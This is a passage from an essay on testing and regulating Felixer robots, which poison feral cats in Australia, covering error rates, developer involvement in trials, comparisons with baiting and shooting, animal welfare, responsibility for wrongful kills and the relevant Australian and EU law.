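Trap-nights are also a poor measure of how hard the test was. A device beside a busy kangaroo track may get more hard cases in a week than one on bare sand gets in two months. Counting how often kangaroos passed the AI model's camera would allow a fairer comparison, and would show whether the camera had correctly ignored many kangaroos or few had passed it.

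### What a finished trial leaves out

A trial can include thousands of passes and still miss the riskiest time of year. At Central Perup, the photo-only stage ran from late October to early January and the live stage from January to late March. Wayne and colleagues note that tammar wallabies can be especially active around dawn and dusk in summer and autumn, so the photo-only stage may have missed some of the riskiest weeks. They suggest switching the devices off at those times.

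Rare visitors are even easier to miss. An animal that passes a device once a year on average has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing during a two-week trial and a 22 per cent chance during a three-month one. Malleefowl, large ground-dwelling birds, live in the forest trial's wider region, and the Australian guidance warns that older Felixers may pose an unacceptable risk to them. They are not among the species the devices identified in the trial, so it provides no direct evidence about how the devices would classify them. This gap is probably harmless because malleefowl tolerate a large dose of 1080.

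Ecological effects take longer still to appear. Wayne and colleagues compared cat activity in the 28 days before and after each live stage. That is a reasonable period for detecting a drop in cat numbers, but if rats or rabbits multiplied once the cats had gone, the increase might take several breeding seasons to become noticeable.

The device can also change. If the 11 software updates during the Strzelecki trial were evenly spaced and reached every device, each of the 12 versions ran for fewer than 390 trap-nights and encountered about 115 kangaroos. A version that made no errors in 115 kangaroo passes could still have a true error rate of up to 2.6 per cent. The trial's overall specificity of 99.93 per cent therefore covers several software versions, and a manager who buys a Felixer today gets a later one. The forest trial tested laser devices, so its results do not apply to the AI model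 that Wayne and colleagues recommend trying next.

### The developers' part in the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. John Read, the manufacturer's founder, is an author of the Strzelecki, South Australian and Tasmanian studies. He also reviewed the forest trial's report, and some error rates it gives for other sites come from his personal communications. The 2020 New South Wales order required users to hold a training certificate from the company.

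There are good reasons for the developers to be involved, since they know the machine best and during the trials they fixed faults that an outside team might only have recorded. Their involvement has not prevented bad results from being published, as Read co-wrote the paper that reported the 23 per cent error rate for devils. In the Strzelecki trial, other researchers handled the Felixer data, and the team placed it in a public archive.

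Subtler choices are a greater concern, such as where to test a device and which errors to discount. For example, Wayne and colleagues list an earlier study, led by Read, in which Felixers classified tammar wallabies as targets in 21 of 218 passes. They attribute the errors to a rock blocking a sensor. A developer looking for software faults can reasonably exclude such errors. But rocks, ruts and mud are normal on bush tracks, so a manager needs an error rate that includes these errors.

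State agencies have provided a partial check. Western Australian government staff helped run the forest trial using devices their department had bought, and a Victorian government institute found the high error rate for hares. A stronger safeguard would be to have someone outside the company set the error limits, the minimum number of passes and the rules for excluding errors before a trial begins.

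### When a robot should go back a stage

Most of the gaps above are reasons to repeat an earlier stage, at least briefly. A manager who changes the setting or moves the device among new species should return to photo-only mode, as the forest researchers did before using the standard setting live. The same applies if the device has shifted on its base or the site has filled with young animals since the last test. A wrong shot at a species that one cartridge could kill should also prompt a return to photo-only mode, even if the pooled rate remains well below the limit.

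Repeating months of fieldwork after every software update would be impractical. Developers could first run the new version on recordings of earlier passes, including every known error, provided that the device had saved all the data the new version needs. This would quickly reveal whether an update had made the device worse at recognising kangaroos, but not whether it had changed the timing of the shot, as with the 60-millisecond delay that made a Felixer miss a cat. Developers should therefore still test each new version on a few devices in the field before updating the rest.

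A manager can also decide in advance how many errors will end a live stage. Suppose the rule is to return the device to photo-only mode after two wrong firings in the first 200 non-target passes. A device with a true error rate of 0.25 per cent would be sent back unnecessarily about 9 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 2 per cent would be caught about 91 per cent of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad devices but interrupt more good ones. For an endangered animal with little tolerance of the poison, a manager might reasonably end the live stage after the first error.

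### The comparison with modified mosquitoes

Genetically modified mosquitoes pose a similar problem, because developers cannot learn everything about them indoors and may not be able to undo a mistake outdoors. The World Health Organization's guidance divides their testing into four phases: laboratory studies, confined field trials, staged open releases, and surveillance after wider use begins. The early phases resemble a robot's tests on recorded images and captive animals, and the staged releases resemble restricted live use.

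Genetically modified mosquitoes are harder to recall than robots. Some carry a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, so even a small release could have effects far beyond the test site. Others carry changes that die out once releases stop. A Felixer does not breed, and a manager can switch it off, although this cannot undo the deaths it has already caused. It is therefore reasonable to allow robots into the field after less testing than a gene drive would need.

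Robots need closer attention than released mosquitoes in one respect, because a manufacturer can change the software in a whole fleet overnight. A mosquito's genes can mutate after release, but its developers cannot rewrite them in every mosquito at once. Surveillance after approval is therefore at least as important for robots, and the records have to show which software version each robot was running. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an update has made a robot more dangerous.

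## Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Moseby and colleagues were willing to accept Felixer firings in up to 5 per cent of non-target passes, ten times the pesticide regulator's later limit of 0.5 per cent. How much harm to accept depends on what the device achieves and on what would happen to wildlife without it, so counting errors cannot show which limit is right.

The usual argument for the Felixer compares it with other ways of dealing with feral cats:

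1. Existing control methods harm native animals, and so does leaving the cats alone.
2. For each cat it removes, the robot harms fewer non-target animals than those methods do.
3. The robot replaces those methods instead of adding to them.
4. Managers should therefore use the robot.

The first premise has good support. *Feral cat control using Felixer traps*, a project page from the Western Australian land-management group South West NRM, reports that feral cats kill 1.7 billion native animals a year. Moseby and colleagues cite an estimate of up to six million feral cats in Australia. Together these figures imply that each cat kills at least 280 native animals a year on average, although a national average is a poor guide to any one reserve.

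### Baits, traps and shooting

Other control methods also harm native animals, but researchers have measured that harm in different ways. The bait figures below are from studies that Pedler and colleagues cite, and the trap figures are from Wayne and colleagues' report on the forest trial.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fox and wild-dog baits, Sturt National Park | Birds removed 57.5% of baits; foxes and wild dogs took none |
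| Cat baits, Queensland | Cats ate 3.1% of baits; 11 other species ate enough for a lethal dose |
| Cat baits, Arid Recovery | Native animals took an average of 14–57% of baits |
| Leghold traps on platforms, Western Australia | 45% of the non-targets caught suffered injuries and 12% died |
| Felixers, Strzelecki Desert | 10 shots at non-target animals and 292 at cats |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a bird that carries off a bait may not eat it. Testing the second premise requires a common measure, the number of non-target animals harmed for each cat killed. In the Strzelecki trial, six of the nine shots at collared cats were fatal. If that rate held for all 292 shots, the devices killed about 195 cats and fired at one non-target animal for every 20 cats killed, probably without harming it.

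The ratio for baits can only be a rough guess. In Queensland, managers laid about 32 baits for each one that a cat ate. If native animals there took the same share of baits as at Arid Recovery, they took between 4.5 and 18 for each one that a cat ate. Even at the low end, baiting would do more harm than the Felixers if as few as 2 per cent of those baits injured or killed the animal that took them. This estimate combines figures from two very different places, but the gap is wide enough to make the second premise plausible for baits in the desert.

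The premise does not hold everywhere, as the errors with hares in Victoria and devils in Tasmania show. A manager therefore has to check the ratio at each site and recheck it as cats become scarce.

The Felixer's advantage over shooting is less clear. Moseby and colleagues claim that no other method matches the Felixer's specificity "aside from shooting", which lets the shooter look at each animal first. Neither they nor Pedler and colleagues give an error rate for shooters, so there is no evidence that the robot harms fewer non-targets than a competent professional. Shooting can also be fast. The costs that Pedler and colleagues report imply that a shooter with a thermal scope and a drone killed about 38 cats in five nights in August 2023, while the Felixers fired at 11 during the whole month.

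The Felixer's main advantage over shooting and trapping is that it requires less labour. Moseby's team took about 18 hours to install 20 devices, which fired at 33 cats in six weeks. Just outside the site, trapping and shooting removed 72 cats in about 800 hours. The rate was nearly two cats per hour of labour for the Felixers and 0.09 for the other methods, but the Felixer figure leaves out maintenance and photo review. The difference would be smaller in the Strzelecki Desert, where faults took up much more staff time.

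### How many cats the robot removes

Harm to native animals is hard to justify if the robot doesn't reduce the number of cats. The strongest evidence of a reduction comes from Moseby and colleagues' fenced paddock, where the estimated number of cats fell from 48 to 17 in six weeks while cat activity in the neighbouring paddock stayed about the same. Other estimates of the decline ranged from 40 per cent, based on camera detections, to 73 per cent, based on tracks. A professional shooter killed the remaining 19 cats.

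The researchers calculated that the Felixers could have killed the remaining cats in another three weeks at the same rate of firing. This estimate is probably optimistic, because four of the 20 devices never recorded a cat, and the researchers suspect that some survivors lived mostly out of reach of a Felixer. With fewer cats left, cats would also pass each device less often.

The paddock's fence prevented new cats from replacing the dead ones, and the paddock had about nine times as many devices per square kilometre as the partly open area in the Strzelecki Desert. In the partly open area, Pedler and colleagues recorded 19 cat detections per 100 camera-nights, 58 per cent fewer than the 46 outside. They compared only one area of each kind, and cats may have entered the two at different rates, so the Felixers may not explain the whole difference.

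Before the devices went in, the researchers estimated a density of 0.35 cats per square kilometre, or about 36 cats in the whole area. Over the next 17 months the devices fired at cats 190 times, more than five times per cat in that estimate. The devices fired at some cats more than once, and cat numbers may have risen along with their prey, but new cats evidently kept arriving, so managers would have to keep killing cats to keep the numbers down.

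Results from the wetter south-west are weaker. South West NRM reports that four trials reduced cat activity "by up to 49%" and suggests that native wildlife could benefit in the long term. These appear to be the four trials in which Wayne and colleagues found only one significant fall relative to a comparison area. The 49 per cent is a maximum rather than a typical result, and 15 weeks is too short to demonstrate a long-term benefit. Modelling had suggested that Felixers could cut cat density by more than 80 per cent.

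More native animals should survive when there are fewer cats, but neither the paddock study nor the Strzelecki study measured whether they did. Rats or rabbits may also increase and do some of the same damage.

### Replacing other methods or adding to them

The third premise is the weakest, because most managers add Felixers to what they already do. Pedler and colleagues recommend combining them with other tools. To remove a single cat from a fenced reserve, they used five Felixers, 210 trap-nights of cage traps, 540 trap-nights of leghold traps and 15 nights of spotlighting. After the Kangaroo Island trial, an official quoted by Natural Resources Kangaroo Island said that eradicating the island's cats would take "the full suite of tools".

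The added harm depends on whether Felixers replace baits or are used alongside them. If baiting harms 20 native animals a year and Felixers would harm two, replacing the baits reduces the total from 20 to two, but adding Felixers increases it to 22. In that case, the manager has to decide whether removing more cats justifies harming two more native animals, and the poor record of baits is no longer relevant. The same is true where nobody controlled cats before, because the alternative is to do nothing.

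Managers combine methods partly because cats prefer live prey and mostly ignore baits when it is plentiful. A device that doesn't rely on hunger can still work then. But one method can undermine another. Pedler and colleagues cite trials in which up to 40 per cent of cats that researchers had already caught and collared avoided Felixers at first, about twice the rate for other cats. If heavy trapping makes the survivors warier of Felixers, the two methods together will remove fewer cats than their separate results suggest.

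Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A robot could do less harm than baits and still be worse than another option, such as a fence, or a net trap from which staff can release animals caught by mistake. Even a small amount of harm per cat can add up to a large total if managers install thousands of devices.

### Proof before release, and the cost of waiting

Someone could accept that Felixers usually do less harm than baits and still demand stronger proof where a mistake could be irreversible, such as in a small population of endangered wallabies. On this precautionary view, the worse and more permanent the possible loss, the more evidence a manager needs before switching a device to live mode.

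The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Critics can cite this to support restrictions on an unproven robot, but conservationists can also cite it to support using the robot against feral cats, which also threaten native species with irreversible loss.

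*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, a University of Melbourne paper by Coghlan and Parker (2023), generalizes the conservationist's reply. It counts "foregone benefits" as a type of harm, so failing to use a helpful technology can harm animals, just as using a dangerous one can. Coghlan and Parker think some of these omissions may deserve blame.

Suppose, for example, that cats kill 20 bettongs a year at a reserve and Felixers would halve that number. Ten more bettongs would then die during a year of further testing. Suppose too that there is a 5 per cent chance that the device has a hidden flaw that would kill 100 bettongs before anyone noticed, and that the extra testing would certainly reveal it. If the device is deployed now, the expected loss from the flaw is five bettongs, which is less than the ten lost by waiting.

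That reasoning is sound if the reserve has 4,000 bettongs. If it has only 100, the flaw would wipe out the population, while births might replace the ten lost by waiting. In an average, 100 deaths count as ten times as bad as ten, but losing a whole population is worse than that. The case for more testing is therefore strongest for small populations and for species in which one cartridge could kill an animal, and weak for common species that tolerate the poison.

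The harm caused by waiting also depends on how well the robot works. In a forest where Felixers barely reduce cat activity, a year's delay does little harm. Managers can also keep shooting and trapping cats during a photo-only stage, so the robot should be compared with the existing programme. An advocate who attributes all the damage done by feral cats to the delay assumes that the robot would prevent all of it.

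van Wynsberghe and Donhauser raise a problem that appears only once a robot succeeds. An ecosystem may come to rely on it, in which case they suggest that its users might have a duty to maintain it indefinitely. For example, if reintroduced bilbies survive in an area only because Felixers hold down cat numbers, they could disappear when the funding ends. They would also depend on the manufacturer staying in business to repair the devices. Managers face a similar problem with fences and baits, which also need money every year, but a local contractor can mend a fence.

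### Counting the cat's suffering

So far the argument has treated a dead cat purely as a benefit. Many people who care about animal welfare object that a feral cat can suffer as much as a bilby can. Coghlan and Parker assess harm to individual animals, not species, and distinguish five types according to how people cause it. The Felixer could cause all five:

| Type of harm | How a Felixer might cause it |
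|---|---|
| Intentional, and illegal or widely condemned | Someone uses a live device to poison a neighbour's pets |
| Intentional, but legal or widely accepted | A feral cat dies of 1080 |
| Unintentional and direct | The device shoots a wallaby by mistake |
| Unintentional and indirect | Rats multiply after the cats die and eat more chicks |
| Foregone benefit | A manager leaves the device switched off and cats kill bilbies |

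How bad the cat's death is depends partly on whether death itself harms an animal. Coghlan and Parker describe philosophers who deny that it does, perhaps because they think animals have no desires about the future that death could frustrate. On that view, only the suffering involved in dying counts. Others argue that death takes away all the good experiences the animal would have had, so even a painless death can be a serious harm.

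The collared cats in the Strzelecki Desert stopped moving, on average, about 3.4 hours after a Felixer shot them with poison, though they may have felt normal until it took effect. A well-aimed bullet kills much faster, so a person who takes the cat's suffering seriously has a reason to prefer a good shooter even if the robot never makes a mistake.

Conservationists mainly answer that sparing a cat does not prevent suffering, because cats kill their prey, often painfully. If one cat kills hundreds of native animals a year, its own bad death may prevent many others. Welfare critics can accept this reasoning and still question how many bad deaths this prevents, because some of the prey would otherwise have starved or been killed by another predator, and a new cat may soon take over the dead one's territory.

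Eradication is easier to defend than endless control because, if it succeeds, the killing stops and the benefit continues. Felixer trials are part of the cat eradication efforts on Kangaroo Island and Christmas Island (Peel-Harvey Catchment Council, 2023). In an open landscape such as the Strzelecki Desert, managers have to keep killing cats every year and weigh each death against the prey that cat would have taken.

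Conservationists also answer that a species has value beyond the welfare of its members. Many of the animals that cats eat are in danger of extinction, while cats are not. Better counts of suffering cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what to count. Coghlan and Parker consider only harm to individuals, so they leave out the loss of species, which matters most to many conservationists.

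Another limitation of the framework is that it doesn't weight the harms it identifies, so that people with different moral views can all use it. The category of foregone benefits is especially open to abuse, because an advocate can nearly always describe some benefit a robot might bring. A manager should ask for the same quality of evidence for that benefit as for the harm.

The welfare objection applies much less to the robot that injects starfish. Coghlan and Parker focus on animals that can feel, and starfish have no brain, so there is far less reason to think the injection makes them suffer.

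### Who is responsible for a wrongful death

In a hypothetical case, a land manager runs a Felixer in photo-only mode near a colony of endangered rock-wallabies, and its error rate stays within the regulator's limit. A trained operator then levels the ground, loads the cartridges and switches the device to live mode. Two months later, the device mistakes a young rock-wallaby for a cat and sprays it with poisonous gel. The wallaby licks off the gel and dies. This case separates four kinds of responsibility.

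The maker designed the rule that classified the wallaby as a cat. The maker is at fault if it knew about such errors and did not warn buyers, or if it marketed the device for use near rock-wallabies without testing it on them. The land manager decided to use poison near an endangered species. Meeting an overall error limit does not fully excuse that decision, because the manager could have separately checked how the device classified passing rock-wallabies.

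The operator followed the instructions and bears little blame for the first death, but must report it and switch the device off. The regulator chose a limit above zero and allowed managers to pool errors across species.

Perhaps none of them was negligent. But a regulator that sets an error limit above zero accepts some wrong shots in advance, so the death was a foreseeable result of its rule and of the manager's decision to rely on it. Both should have to publicly justify accepting that risk, even if a court would not hold them liable. If a second rock-wallaby dies the same way, most of the blame falls on whoever knew about the first death and left the device running.

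van Wynsberghe and Donhauser begin from a simpler division between designers and users. They consider it unfair to hold users responsible for a development process in which they had no part. They see a closer link for ecobots, because engineers usually design them for a particular place and purpose, and they advise designers and users to work together.

Software that learns makes it harder to divide responsibility between maker and manager. If the manager's staff had retrained an AI Felixer for the site and labelled some pictures of rock-wallabies as cats, they would have helped cause the error. A contract between maker and manager could state who checks the labels and who approves the retrained version.

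Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden (2020) add in *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics* that a change in a robot's function calls for a new ethical evaluation, and that researchers may not notice the need for one. For example, switching the Felixer from photo-only to live mode turns it from a camera into a weapon without changing its appearance.

The principle is harder to apply to a software update, which leaves the device's function the same but may put a different species at risk. Neither paper on environmental robots ranks the values at stake, and van Wynsberghe and Donhauser deliberately avoid choosing between ethical theories. Their work helps a manager see which questions to ask, but not decide how many rock-wallabies it is acceptable to lose in order to reduce the number of cats.

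### What the law covers

Australian governments regulate the Felixer largely through its poison. Under the national code for agricultural and veterinary chemicals, the APVMA considers whether a product is likely to have unintended effects that harm animals or the environment. The code leaves the APVMA to judge how much risk is too much, and the 0.5 per cent limit is one result of that judgement.

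Pedler and colleagues report that, besides the regulator's permit, their Strzelecki research needed a state scientific licence, a risk assessment by the National Parks and Wildlife Service and approval from their university's animal ethics committee. Such committees review research, so a land manager who uses a registered Felixer for routine pest control would not normally need their approval. Harm to the cats may therefore receive less scrutiny once the trials are over.

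Wildlife law protects native animals regardless of what kills them. Australian states generally make it an offence to kill a protected animal without a licence or other legal authority. The federal Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act also requires approval for actions likely to have a significant impact on a nationally threatened species. Killing one rock-wallaby would probably not meet that test unless the population was tiny. Whether it broke state law would depend on the state's rules about accidental killing and on what the manager knew.

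If a robot killed with a blade or a bolt instead of poison, pesticide law would no longer apply. The robot would then not be subject to the error limit, the cap on cartridges or the compulsory photo-only stage, unless another authority imposed something similar. Laws on animal cruelty and trapping would still apply, and firearms law might if the robot fired a projectile. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules for people who shoot or for traps that close on whatever touches them, so the rules do not normally limit the error rate of recognition software.

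England's rules on spring traps offer a partial model. Under the Pests Act 1954, the government has to approve most types of spring trap, and its approvals specify which animals people may use them on and under what conditions. A similar system could set error limits for a mechanical robot, with a separate limit for each species it might meet. It is doubtful whether a robot with an electric blade would count as a spring trap under current law.

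The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, does little to fill this gap. Its purpose is to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. It also covers the environment "where applicable", but its specific environmental requirements mainly concern machines that apply pesticides to plants. The maker of a robotic mower therefore has a clearer duty to consider the danger to a pet dog than the danger to a hedgehog.

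The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor receive information and stop them from a distance. This could help wildlife if the supervisor was watching for animals, but a stationary device like the Felixer would probably fall outside the rule. The regulation excludes weapons, and it is unclear whether a machine built to kill animals would count as one.

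The Habitats Directive, the main protection for wild animals in the EU, requires member states to prohibit the deliberate killing of strictly protected species. In *Commission v Spain* (2006), a case about fox snares in an area where otters might live, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a killing is deliberate if the person intended it or at least accepted that it might happen. The Commission lost, partly because it had not proved that otters were present.

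A robot's records could supply that kind of proof. If a photo-only trial showed a device mistaking otters for mink, a manager who then switched it to live mode would find it hard to deny having accepted the risk of killing an otter. Skipping the trial would leave less evidence, so unless regulators make such trials compulsory, managers could have a legal reason to avoid them.
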